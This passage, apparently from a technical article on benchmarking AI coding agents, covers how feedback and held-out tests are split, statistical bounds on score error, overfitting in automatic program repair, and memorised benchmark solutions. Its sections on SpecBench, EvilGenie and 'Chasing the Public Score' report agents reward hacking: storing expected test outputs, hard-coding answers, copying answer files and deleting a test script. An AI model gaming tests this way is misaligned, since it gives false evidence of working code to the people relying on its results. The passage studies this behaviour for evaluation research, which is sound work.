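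Ben Sghaier and colleagues conclude that the models disregard the prohibition. "Disregard" may be a little harsh, since it is hard to see how a model could write code as though part of its prompt were absent. Either way, for a benchmark builder, a test in the prompt is a feedback test, whatever instructions accompany it.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues also tried showing the models only about half of each task's tests, while still counting a task as solved only if the code passed all the tests. Every model kept between 60% and 64% of its gain from seeing the full set. The visible half must often have clarified the task well enough for the code to pass the other half too, though on some tasks the code may previously have failed only tests in the visible half.

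A project's older tests can also help a model, even if they don't cover the new behaviour. Cuadron and Gupta ran the same requests with and without the human-written tests for earlier requests in the repository, and kept the fail-to-pass tests for the new request hidden both times. GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded around 93% to 95% of the time without the earlier tests and 4 to 5 percentage points more often with them, so the tests eliminated more than half of the failures. Technical differences between the two runs made the results for two other models unusable.

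Cuadron and Gupta give two reasons for the gain. The earlier tests showed the agent when it had broken something that used to work, and they also revealed names, function signatures and conventions that the hidden tests relied on. Comparing results with all the tests to results with none cannot show how much each reason contributed.

When a benchmark divides tests by date, as SWE-bench does, a model can learn something from the old tests about what the new ones require, even if the two sets have no tests in common. Two benchmarks that hide their grading tests equally well can therefore differ in difficulty simply because one leaves more of the old tests in the repository.

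### Why a held-out verdict must not return to the model

Cuadron and Gupta's results suggest that telling a model only whether it passed the held-out tests can raise its score. Across ten models, the average share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59% when the models were told that a request had failed, without details, and were allowed one repair per failure.

The repairs seem to have been real, because after an agent repaired its code in response to the message, its next request failed about as often as it did on code that had passed the first time. This helps people who want working software. But the score now measures how well the agent does when it sees test verdicts as it works, and the tests that produced those verdicts have become feedback tests.

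Machine learning competitions ran into this problem years earlier. Participants submit predictions, see their score on a public leaderboard and submit again, sometimes hundreds of times. The competition host Kaggle therefore splits its withheld data in two, as described in *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015). Kaggle uses one part for the leaderboard during the contest and the other to rank the entries after it ends. Participants often reported that their public scores were higher than their final ones. The leaderboard data corresponds to feedback tests, and the data for the final ranking corresponds to held-out tests.

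A short calculation shows how much repeated answers can distort a score in an idealised case. Let *p* be a program's true pass rate over all the tests that someone might reasonably write for a task, and let *q* be its pass rate on *n* held-out tests. Suppose those tests are independent random draws, and the program was finished before anyone drew them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, then limits the chance that the two rates differ by more than ε:

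$$\Pr(|q-p|>\varepsilon)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

A model that receives results from the held-out tests finishes its program after those tests are drawn, so the inequality no longer applies directly. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) handles this case by counting the possible sequences of answers. If the model's random choices are fixed in advance, its first program is settled before any test runs, and each revision depends only on the answers so far. Two pass/fail answers can come in four sequences, each leading to one final program. With *k* answers there are at most 2^*k* final programs, all of which could be listed before the tests are drawn.

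Hoeffding's inequality applies to each program on that list. The chance that at least one of them has a misleading score is no greater than the sum of the individual chances:

$$\Pr(|q-p|>\varepsilon)\le 2^k\cdot 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small probability *d* and solving for ε gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2+\ln(2/d)}{2n}}.$$

With probability at least 1 − *d*, the held-out score of the final program is within ε of its true pass rate. For *d* = 0.05, the limits are:

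| Held-out tests | No answers returned | 10 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.73 | no useful limit |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

With 100 tests, ten pass/fail answers increase the possible error from 14 percentage points to 23. Getting back to 14 would take about 288 tests. Returning the names of the failing tests even once could give the model 100 binary answers, which would raise the possible error to 60 points. SWE-bench tasks have about nine fail-to-pass tests on average, close to the top row of the table, where the guarantee is weak even before the model receives any feedback.

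These limits assume the worst case, in which a model extracts as much as possible from every answer. Most models revising a date parser don't do this. The limit is also too high if the loop stops at the first pass, as it does in the firmware study. The answers can then only be a run of failures, perhaps ending in a pass, which leaves *k* + 1 possible final programs instead of 2^*k*. For 100 tests and ten answers, the limit falls from 0.23 to about 0.17.

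In other ways the calculation is too optimistic, because real test suites break its assumptions. Maintainers write several tests for the bug they have just fixed and none for the bug nobody has noticed, rather than drawing tests at random, so a high pass rate may be weak evidence about behaviour they didn't test. The tests are also not independent, since near-copies tend to pass or fail together. If 100 tests were 20 groups of five near-copies, the limit without feedback would be about 0.30 instead of 0.14.

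The argument also requires that the held-out tests affect the model's possible programs only through the *k* answers. This condition fails if the tests were in the model's training data. It also fails if a developer checks each new version of a model on the same benchmark and keeps the changes that raise the score. The held-out results then shape the next version, even though no single run returns them to the model.

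Two methods release some information about withheld data more safely. Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, which compares a result on the visible data with the same result on the withheld data. If the two are close, it only confirms that they are. If they differ, it returns the withheld result with random noise added. Blum and Hardt propose the Ladder, a leaderboard that publishes a new score only when a submission clearly beats the participant's previous best. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so participants can't tune their submissions to small chance gains. The possible error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's grows far more slowly.

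Both methods were designed for large sets of withheld data. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that severely inflates participants' scores on the Ladder when the sample is small. Nine hidden tests for a bug fix are a very small sample, so for most code benchmarks it is safer to run the held-out tests once, after the model's last revision, and send nothing back to the model.

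## Code fitted to the feedback tests

Once a model has finished revising, a benchmark can run both sets of tests on the final code and compute the feedback gap, the pass rate on the feedback tests minus the pass rate on the held-out tests. In the calendar library, with 1900 and 2024 as the feedback tests and 2100 and 2000 held out, the gaps are:

| Version of the function | Feedback tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Feedback gap |
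|---|---|---|---|
| Old code | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 points |
| Old code with an exception for 1900 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 50 points |
| Rule that excludes every century year | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 50 points |
| Correct code | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 points |

A small gap doesn't mean that the code is good. The old code has no gap because it does equally badly on the feedback tests and the held-out tests. A large gap can have more than one cause, since the crude exception for 1900 and the genuine attempt at the leap-year rule both have a gap of 50 points.

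Many studies report a stricter measure. They take the programs that pass every feedback test and report the share that fail at least one held-out test. A program that passes all its feedback tests and 99 of 100 held-out tests has a gap of only one percentage point, but it counts as a failure by this measure.

### Repair tools before language models

The comparison dates from 2015, when Smith, Barr and colleagues examined two automatic program repair tools (*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*). Most earlier evaluations had judged a repair with the same tests the tool used to find it.

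Neither tool used a language model. GenProg randomly deletes pieces of code or copies them from elsewhere in the program, and combines the more successful edits until some version passes every test. TrpAutoRepair tries one random edit at a time. The tests are each tool's only information about what the program should do.

The programs were 998 buggy student submissions from an introductory C course with six small assignments, such as finding the median of three numbers. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements. Smith and colleagues generated the other, mostly with a tool called KLEE, to exercise every branch of the instructor's solution. The main experiment used the instructor's tests to guide the repair and held out the generated tests.

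GenProg and TrpAutoRepair each found patches for nearly 60% of the 778 programs. The median patch from each tool passed 75% of the held-out tests, and the averages were 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair. Since these patches passed all their feedback tests by definition, the average gaps between feedback and held-out pass rates were about 31 and 28 points.

Smith and colleagues then swapped the two suites, so that the generated tests guided the repair and the instructor's tests graded it. The patches did much worse on the held-out tests than before. Even with the same tools and assignments, the size of the gap therefore depends heavily on which suite guides the repair and which one grades it.

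The students' own repairs also overfitted, and neither tool did significantly better. The course's grading system showed students only how many of the instructor's tests each submission passed. They never saw the tests, so they could hardly have written exceptions for particular inputs. A programmer can evidently produce a gap between feedback and held-out results just by stopping when the feedback tests pass.

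The instructor's versions of these programs had only 13 to 24 lines. In *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, Motwani, Soto and colleagues extended the experiment to 357 real bugs from five Java projects. Four repair tools used the developers' tests, and 106 of the bugs got a patch from at least one tool. The researchers then generated independent test suites and kept only the 71 bugs for which the new suite ran every line of the methods that the developers had changed and at least 80% of the lines in the changed classes. The median suite had 648 tests.

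Depending on the tool, between 13.8% and 46.1% of the patches passed every independent test. On average, the same patches passed about 96% of these tests, which would be a gap of only four points. That gap is misleading by itself, because the buggy programs had already passed 98.3% of the independent tests before any repair. A bug usually affects a small part of a large program, so even a useless patch passes most tests.

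Motwani and colleagues therefore compared each patched program with the unpatched one. Even when they counted only each tool's best patch for each bug, 89 of 137 patches did not increase the number of independent tests the program passed, and 39 of those 89 decreased it.

### Language models and generated tests

Ahmed and Shinnar used 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified to check whether language models have the same problem. For each task, the repair system Agentless wrote a patch, and another system, e-Otter++, wrote a test from the issue text. The generated test served as the feedback test, and the project's own grading tests were held out. If a patch failed the generated test, a refinement loop could revise the patch, the test or both.

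| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First patches that passed the generated test | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed the held-out tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Patches that passed after refinement was added | 251 | 198 |
| Of these, failed the held-out tests | 64 (25.5%) | 71 (35.9%) |

Agentless wrote the first patches without e-Otter++'s test, so it cannot have fitted them to that test, although Ahmed and Shinnar call all four percentages overfitting rates. The 21.8% and 33.0% show how often a patch passed a machine-written test but failed the maintainers' tests before any refinement.

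Some of those failures probably come from bad tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, e-Otter++ wrote a test that failed on the old code and passed on the reference solution for only 63% of tasks. A model that wrote both the patch and the test may also have misread the issue the same way twice.

The refinement loop received the 220 Claude patches that had failed their generated tests, and got 22 of them to pass those tests. Of those 22, 15 failed the held-out tests after refinement (the combined figure of 25.5% counts 14). The other seven passed, a net gain of four over the three that had passed before refinement, because the loop fixed six patches and broke two.

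In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) audited 39 sources on whether patches that pass their tests are correct. They point out that in the increase from 21.8% to 25.5%, both numbers in the fraction change, from 50 of 229 to 64 of 251, and that the result doesn't show that every form of refinement makes code worse. The patches that entered the loop had already failed a test, so they probably came from harder tasks. Refinement helped slightly on those tasks, but passing the generated test became much weaker evidence that the code was right.

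In some cases the model clearly fit its code to the test. One issue in astropy, an astronomy library, concerned double quotes that turned into single quotes when a piece of text was empty. The refined code chained three text replacements just to produce the output that the generated test required.

Hiding the test from the models did not lower the share of patches that failed the held-out tests. When the test was visible, 44 refined patches from the two models passed it, and 28 of those (64%) failed the held-out tests. When it was hidden, 35 passed it, and 25 of those (71%) failed the held-out tests. The samples are small, and the models still learned whether their code had passed. But if most of the failures came from copying details out of the test, hiding it should have reduced the failure rate.

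Better feedback tests made more difference. When Ahmed and Shinnar revealed the project's real fail-to-pass tests instead, 5.8% of Claude's patches that passed them (13 of 223) and 11.3% of GPT-4o's (22 of 194) failed the held-out pass-to-pass tests. These rates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the held-out tests no longer checked the repair itself. They measure how often a patch that fixed the reported fault, as far as the real tests could detect, broke something else.

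### One repair with human-written tests

People wrote all of CodeAssay's tests and checked them against each task's description, which avoids the uncertainty about machine-written tests. The feedback and held-out tests come from the same files, so their difficulty should be similar. Siddeeq and colleagues ran seven models on the 185 tasks, using two prompts per model. If a model's first program failed a feedback test, the model received the failure report and wrote one replacement.

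Depending on the model and prompt, between 0 and 38 first programs failed their feedback tests. The single repair raised the share of tasks whose programs passed all held-out tests by 0 to 3.8 percentage points. GPT-4o gained the most, from 83.2% to 87.0%. At least with these models and tasks, feedback somewhat improved results on tests the model had not seen.

GPT-4o-mini's repairs made four programs pass the held-out tests and three others fail them, a net gain of one. Siddeeq and colleagues consider the three new failures consistent with overfitting to the feedback tests.

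Three programs are too few to draw a conclusion. The model writes a complete new program each time, so a new mistake may be ordinary variation between attempts. The three programs had also failed a feedback test before the repair, so they were never fully correct. CodeAssay would have counted them as solved because it grades only on the held-out tests.

Reporting the score before and after repair is still useful, because a final score of 87.0% could come from a model that wrote good first programs or from one that needed many repairs. Siddeeq and colleagues give both scores, so readers can tell how much the feedback contributed.

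### Larger programs have larger gaps

The gaps are far larger in SpecBench. Zhao and colleagues ran about 2,000 attempts at its 30 tasks with three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source agent they paired with several other companies' models. Nearly all the models passed almost every feedback test, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code had average gaps of about 43 to 48 points, depending on how the outer program chose which version of the code to revise next.

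Zhao and colleagues found that the worst gaps grew with the size of the task. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. This trend implies a rise of about 50 points from the smallest task, a 1,500-line parser, to the largest, a 110,000-line operating system kernel.

Length is a poor guide to any particular run, however, because it accounts for about a fifth of the variation (R-squared = 0.21). Some small programs have more complicated interactions between their parts than large programs that divide into separate pieces.

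Zhao and colleagues suggest that interactions between features multiply faster than tests of single features. A simpler explanation is that larger programs have fewer feedback tests per line. In the benchmark, tasks under 10,000 lines average 53 feedback tests for about 5,100 lines of code, and tasks over 25,000 lines average 54 tests for about 45,600. That is a drop from about ten tests per thousand lines to little more than one, so an agent that stops when they all pass has checked a much smaller share of a large program.

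The most common failures were in programs whose features worked separately but not together. One database passed all its feedback tests but only 35% of its held-out tests. It handled joins and grouping in separate pieces of code, and the grouping code could not find columns that a join had added.

Deliberate exploits were rare, but one shows how choosing by feedback score can select the wrong program. During a run on the C compiler task, Codex wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the feedback tests and 43% of the held-out tests. It later produced a program that stored the expected outputs for the feedback tests and could not compile anything else. That program passed 97% of the feedback tests and none of the held-out tests. The outer program chose between versions by feedback score, so it kept the stored outputs and dropped the real compiler.

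Longer searches did not close the gap, and in several settings they widened it. Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern in an earlier experiment in which agents tried to speed up code. On a set of GPU tasks, the share of code that ran faster on the visible benchmark but no faster in realistic use rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

### Does a gap show cheating?

Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the "reward hacking gap". Reward hacking means raising a measured score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. They attribute any gap to reward hacking because SpecBench's held-out tests add no requirements to the specification.

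By contrast, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *Countdown-Code* that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is "not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking", because ordinary mistakes have the same effect.

Part of the disagreement is about what the term means. Zhao and colleagues apply it to a result, and they accept that the agent that wrote the faulty database was not deliberately hacking. Khalifa and colleagues apply it to the way a program gets its score. Both kinds of failure matter equally to someone who wants working software, but only Khalifa and colleagues' definition helps show whether a model cheats.

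In the main setting of *Countdown-Code*, a model must combine given numbers into a target number, and it can edit both its answer and the file that checks it. The original check covers everything the puzzle asks for, so a model with a wrong answer can pass only by altering the check or the puzzle. If a model passes the check it can edit but fails the hidden one, that proves it cheated.

On ordinary programming problems, passing the visible tests does not by itself show cheating. Khalifa and colleagues showed models up to three tests per problem, and three tests cannot fully define a function. One program returned stored answers for the two visible inputs and zero for everything else. Another attempted a general solution to a problem about time intervals but mishandled overlapping intervals, which the visible tests did not include. Both programs passed the visible tests, but only the first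 is a case of cheating.

To separate such cases, Khalifa and colleagues had a language model judge every solution. They measured its agreement with human judgments using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The values ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, which is good but leaves a fair number of cases where the model and the humans disagreed.

EvilGenie allows a rough count of how often a hidden failure means cheating. Gabor and colleagues gave Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI 154 programming-contest problems each and held out a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten. Fourteen solutions passed all the visible tests and failed a held-out one. Reviewers read them and sorted them by cause:

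| Cause | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking, such as written-in answers | 7 |
| A shortcut that works for many inputs but not all | 3 |
| A correct method that ran too slowly | 3 |
| A missed edge case | 1 |

Seven of the 14 solutions that fit the pattern were clear cases of reward hacking. Five of the seven came from nine ambiguous problems, where the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. The other 145 problems produced nine solutions that fit the pattern, two of which were clear cases of reward hacking.

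The held-out tests also missed three of Claude's shortcuts, which passed every visible and held-out test without solving the general problem. Some of Claude's attempts to hard-code answers failed the visible tests, so a search limited to solutions that passed those tests would have missed them.

The other detection methods had different weaknesses. A check for changes to the test files flagged several runs in which Gemini had deleted the test script after passing, though its solutions were correct. GPT-5 read the submitted code and raised one false alarm on the 145 clear problems, and it missed no case that the reviewers knew of. Apart from spot checks, the reviewers read only the solutions that some method had flagged, so they could have overlooked a case that every method missed. Contest solutions are also short, and Gabor and colleagues note that another study found language models much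 less reliable at judging changes to whole repositories.

Another reason to distinguish gaps from cheating is that they can move in opposite directions as models improve. In SpecBench, models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had smaller gaps. But in *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) found that stronger agents cheated more. They asked 13 agents to build machine-learning models and keep raising a public score. The correct answers used to compute that score were in the agents' files. A language model that read the code found shortcuts, such as copying those answers, in 403 of 1,326 runs. The correlation between an agent's ability and its rate of cheating was 0.77 after five rounds.

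The tasks and the pressure on the agents differed, so the two results don't directly conflict. Both make sense if most of SpecBench's gap comes from unfinished work. An agent that programs better leaves fewer features that fail in combination, whether or not it is also more likely to take an available shortcut.

### Separating the causes

SpecBench's held-out tests are harder than its feedback tests by design. Zhao and colleagues ran both sets of compiler tests on a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, and whose developers had never used SpecBench. The compiler passed 97.8% of the feedback tests and 83.3% of the held-out tests. This gap of 14.5 points gives an idea of how much the difference in difficulty matters.

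That gap cannot come from fitting code to SpecBench's feedback tests, because the compiler was finished before anyone ran them on it. Nearly all of the gap came from held-out tests that check whether a compiler rejects invalid programs. The compiler's developers had worked with a different suite that contains only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues regard the result as reward hacking against that suite. SpecBench users can also treat the gap as an estimate of how large a gap code can have without any feedback from the benchmark.

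The estimate may be low, because half of the 299 held-out tests come from the suite that the developers had used, and the compiler passes that suite in full. Without those 150 tests, the compiler's gap would be about 31 points. The median gap for agents that did use SpecBench's feedback on this task was 55 points, so difficulty and missing kinds of test could account for a substantial part of that gap.

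Zhao and colleagues also added tests of combined features to the feedback side but kept the held-out tests the same. On the database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could make the features work together once it had tests that exposed the failures. On the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed. When an agent still fails after seeing similar tests, the more likely explanation is that the work is too hard for it.

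A random split removes most of this problem. If a builder splits a large test suite at random, neither side is harder except by chance, and code written without feedback should have an average gap near zero. EvilGenie splits its tests at random, and on its clear problems only 1% to 9% of the solutions that passed every visible test failed a held-out one, depending on the agent. EvilGenie's problems are also much smaller than SpecBench's, so the split explains only part of the difference between their results.

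A small experiment by Chen, Lau and colleagues shows code being fitted to a public evaluation set that was as difficult as the private one. They took 1,000 records from a census dataset and used 200 as the public set and another 200 as the private set. Two agents had five runs each at predicting a yes-or-no label. In all ten runs the public score reached 100%, while the private score stayed near 81%. A difference in difficulty can't explain this 19-point gap, and shortcuts were found in the code from every run.

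A builder who cannot split the tests at random can measure the gap before the model receives any feedback. Let *F*₀ and *H*₀ be the feedback and held-out pass rates of the first attempt, and *F*₁ and *H*₁ those of the final code. The growth of the gap is

$$(F_1-H_1)-(F_0-H_0)=(F_1-F_0)-(H_1-H_0).$$

The right-hand side is the improvement on the feedback tests minus the improvement on the held-out tests. Suppose a first attempt passes 70% of the feedback tests and 50% of the held-out tests, and the final code passes 95% and 72%. The final gap is 23 points, of which 20 existed before the model saw any test results and 3 arose during refinement.

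The effect of refinement has to be measured on the same tasks before and after. In Ahmed and Shinnar's figures, 22 of Claude's refined patches passed the generated test. Seven of these also passed the held-out tests, up from three before refinement. Comparing them with unrefined patches would make refinement look severely damaging, because 68% of the refined patches failed the held-out tests, compared with about 22% of the unrefined patches that passed the generated test.

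Even with a random split and a first attempt to compare against, honest work can produce a gap between the feedback and held-out scores. For example, a program might have ten unrelated mistakes, five that each cause one of five feedback tests to fail and five that each cause one of five held-out tests to fail. A programmer who properly fixes the first five, without learning of the others, raises the feedback score from 0% to 100% and leaves the held-out score at 0%, although none of the new code is specific to a test. Real mistakes are seldom so separate, and one good fix often makes several tests pass. But programmers who work from feedback tests fix the mistakes those tests reveal, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones the tests can't detect.

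Small suites add noise to all these comparisons. If a program would pass 90% of any tests like these, and the tests are independent, the standard deviation of its gap is

$$\sqrt{0.9\times0.1\times\left(\frac{1}{n_F}+\frac{1}{n_H}\right)},$$

where *n*_F and *n*_H are the numbers of feedback and held-out tests. SpecBench's database task with SQL queries has 15 feedback tests and 11 held-out tests, which gives about 12 points. With the benchmark's average of 59 and 93 tests, it is about 5 points. For a bug fix with four feedback tests and five held-out tests, it is about 20 points, so a single gap of that size means little.

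Averaging over many tasks cancels much of this noise, but taking the 90th percentile doesn't, because it selects the runs with the largest gaps, including those that are large by chance. Noise may therefore account for part of SpecBench's 90th-percentile gap. It is harder to explain the gap's growth with task size as noise, since the larger tasks have about as many tests as the smaller ones.

Someone has to read the code to find out whether a model wrote it for particular tests or left the work unfinished. Reading the code isn't infallible either. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers judged 189 automatically generated patches. Five developers judged each patch, and all five agreed on only 118 of the patches.

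The absence of a gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the held-out tests may also be weak. Wu and colleagues also describe an audit called PatchDiff, which examined 877 patches that had passed the grading tests in SWE-bench Verified. When the auditors ran all the tests that the projects' developers had written, 68 of the patches failed. The gap can also be zero because the model has memorised the reference solution, which passes both the feedback tests and the held-out tests.

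## Remembered solutions pass both halves of the split

Benchmark builders run every test on the reference solution and keep only the tests that it passes. A model that writes out the reference solution from memory will therefore pass both the feedback tests and the held-out tests. In the calendar library, the maintainer's line passes all four tests, whichever two the builder holds out.

A remembered reference solution passes both the feedback tests and the held-out tests however they are divided, whether by alternating them, drawing them at random, sorting them by date or holding out combinations of features. Its feedback gap is therefore zero, the same as for a correct solution that the model worked out for itself. Measuring how the gap grows during refinement doesn't reveal the recall either, because a model that recalls the answer on its first attempt passes every test both before and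 after refinement.

The recalled code doesn't have to match the original word for word. A version with different variable names passes as long as it behaves the same way on the test inputs. But a copy with one line in the wrong place may fail.

### What recall does to the two scores

A short calculation with made-up numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model remembers the solutions to a share *m* of a benchmark's tasks and passes all the tests for those tasks. On the remaining tasks it passes the feedback tests at rate *a* and the held-out tests at rate *b*. Its overall feedback score *F* and held-out score *H* are

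$$F=m+(1-m)a,\qquad H=m+(1-m)b,$$

and the feedback gap is

$$F-H=(1-m)(a-b).$$

With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.5, the scores change as follows:

| Share of tasks remembered | Feedback score | Held-out score | Feedback gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| 30% | 93% | 65% | 28 points |
| 60% | 96% | 80% | 16 points |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The model is equally good at unfamiliar tasks in every row. Remembering 30% of the solutions raises its held-out score by 15 points and shrinks its gap by 12, so it looks more capable and less overfitted than it is.

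This can rank two models in the wrong order. A second model might remember no solutions and pass 90% of the feedback tests and 60% of the held-out tests. It is better at unfamiliar tasks than the first model, but it ranks below the version of the first model that remembers 30% of the solutions, which passes 65% of the held-out tests. The second model also has a slightly larger gap between its feedback and held-out scores.

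The feedback and held-out scores don't determine what share of the tasks a model remembers. A model that scores 93% on the feedback tests and 65% on the held-out tests could remember 30% of the tasks, or it could remember none and pass at those rates by solving them. It could also remember half the tasks and pass only 30% of the held-out tests on the rest. Any share from zero to 65% is possible, so evidence about memory must come from other sources.

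The calculation assumes that recall always works and that the remembered tasks are as hard as the others. To drop both assumptions, let *r* be the rate at which the model passes the held-out tests on the tasks it remembers, and let *c* be the rate at which it would have passed them without the memory. The held-out score is then too high by

$$m(r-c).$$

With *m* = 0.3, *r* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, this gives the same 15 points as before. If recall sometimes fails and the remembered tasks are easy, say *r* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.8, the inflation is only 3 points. Researchers have estimated *m* in several ways but know much less about *r* and *c*.

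### Remembered tests

A model can also memorize the tests. SWE-bench hides its tests during the run, but they have been on GitHub for years, so they may be in the training data.

A disjoint split prevents the feedback test for 1900 from revealing the held-out test for 2100, but it can't stop a model from already knowing the 2100 test. If the model remembered all four calendar tests, the shortcut `return year in (2000, 2024)` would pass both halves, with no gap between the two scores.

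For someone who wants to use the code, remembered tests are worse than a remembered solution. A remembered solution works, although its score overstates how well the model would do on a new problem. Code built from remembered tests may not work at all on other inputs. The benchmark's builder can catch such code by writing new held-out tests, but a remembered solution will pass those too, because the builder checks the new tests against that same solution.

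A model may need to remember only a small detail to pass the tests. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company's staff had considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require an `edit_only` parameter, which the issue text doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter with this name around version 4.1. It probably learned this from release notes or later code rather than from the tests.

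### Questioning models about their training data

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to automatically question three models: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the ID, description, reference solution and tests, and let it try different prompts over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much each response added to what GPT-5 had already revealed. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not leaked the answer, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

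In the clearest example, GPT-5 gave Gemini only the ID of a Django task and asked for the issue and the fix. The fix replaces `$` with `\Z` in two patterns that check usernames, so that a name can't end with a line break. Gemini wrote out both changes with the correct line numbers, which it could not have worked out from the ID.

The other two examples are weaker evidence than they look. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and a few lines of code word for word from the astronomy library astropy. But the fix deleted those lines, so they were already in the code that an agent working on the task would see. The quotation shows that the model remembered the old file, but it doesn't show that the model remembered the fix.

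GPT-5.2 saw part of a sentence about Django's login code and produced what OpenAI calls the exact reference solution. The new condition, `if username is None or password is None`, is identical, but GPT-5.2 put it before the step where Django tries to fill in a missing username from another field. The real fix puts it after that step. If a site identifies people by email address and its code passes the address to this function as `email` rather than `username`, GPT-5.2's version would reject the login, and any test that logs in this way would fail. The model did label its answer approximate, and it might have put the line in the right place with the repository open. Still, a model can remember a fix well enough to count as contaminated but not well enough to pass the tests.

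OpenAI doesn't say for what share of tasks the models showed strong recall. A questioner that knows the answer and has 15 turns also gives a model far more help than the model gets during an evaluation. The probe therefore shows that models remember some solutions, but not how often this affects their scores. When OpenAI applied the method to SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete reference solution word for word.

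Models sometimes reproduce benchmark problems without being asked to. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes tests on HumanEval, a public set of short Python problems, in which two models answered problem 66 and then wrote out problem 67. The reported leak rates on HumanEval are 73.8% for MiMo-V2.5-Base and 96.3% for ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. Because the problems came out in the benchmark's order, the models had probably trained on a copy of the benchmark and not just on similar code.

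For SWE-bench Verified, Chen, Yang and colleagues offer the best estimate of how much models remember. Human experts broke each issue into pieces, from general to specific, and revealed them to a model a few at a time, starting with the task's ID. The model had no access to the repository, the fix or the tests. After each round the experts looked for correct details that the prompt had not yet mentioned, and graded them:

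| Level of recall | What the model supplied |
|---|---|
| None | nothing specific to the task |
| File or symbol | the files, classes or functions involved |
| Repair logic | the central idea of the fix |
| Patch or test | actual lines of the fix, or details of its tests |

Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recall at the patch or test level on more than 18%. The 65% figure probably reflects a good deal of ordinary knowledge, since a programmer who knew Django well could often name the right file from a clear description or guess the central idea of the repair. The 18% figure is closer to *m* in the calculation above.

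GPT-5.1 solved 44.6% of the tasks in the same study. Suppose it remembered solutions to 18% of the tasks, passed all of those, and would otherwise have solved them at the same rate as the rest. Without the memories, it would have scored about 32%, so they inflated its score by about 12 points. If it could have solved all the remembered tasks anyway, the inflation would be zero.

### Disguising the repository

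Chen, Yang and colleagues then measured how much familiarity with the repositories helped. They disguised the repositories in SWE-bench Verified but kept each fault and its tests the same. Their software rewrote the issue, renamed the project's files, classes and functions, reordered definitions within files, and rewrote the code near the fault without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`. After the agent finished, the software translated the agent's changes back so that the original tests could grade them.

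| Model | Original repositories | Disguised repositories | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 points |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 points |

The Gemini model attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, which may be why its score fell the most. Most of the effect came from renaming, which alone lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewriting the issue lowered them by two points at most.

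A disguise might make any repository harder to work on. To check, the researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks that were newer than the model itself. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, although it needed 8% more actions with it. This is reassuring but not strong evidence, because the sample is small. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model lost about a quarter of its successes with the disguise. A quarter of 19 is only four or five tasks, and chance could hide a loss that small.

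The lost points also aren't a direct measure of remembered solutions. More than 80% of the agents' extra actions went on exploring the code. In one Django task, the agent took 217 actions in the disguised repository and 37 in the original, and submitted the same fix both times. In the disguised version, it could no longer use its knowledge of where things are in Django, which also helps human maintainers. That knowledge doesn't help in a company's private code, so the drop matters for predicting performance there. But a model could remember every fix and still lose points because it had to explore more, or it could recognise a fault despite the disguise, repair it from memory and lose no points.

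### Finding the file without seeing the code

In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the text of an issue and asked which files the fix would change. In one version the models also received a list of the project's files, but they never saw any code.

The researchers compared the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with 500 issues from five other popular Python projects in a dataset called BeetleBox, and with two batches from SWE-rebench, which keeps adding recent tasks. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were:

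| Benchmark | Named every changed file, from the issue alone | Named at least one, from the issue alone | Named at least one, with the file list |
|---|---|---|---|
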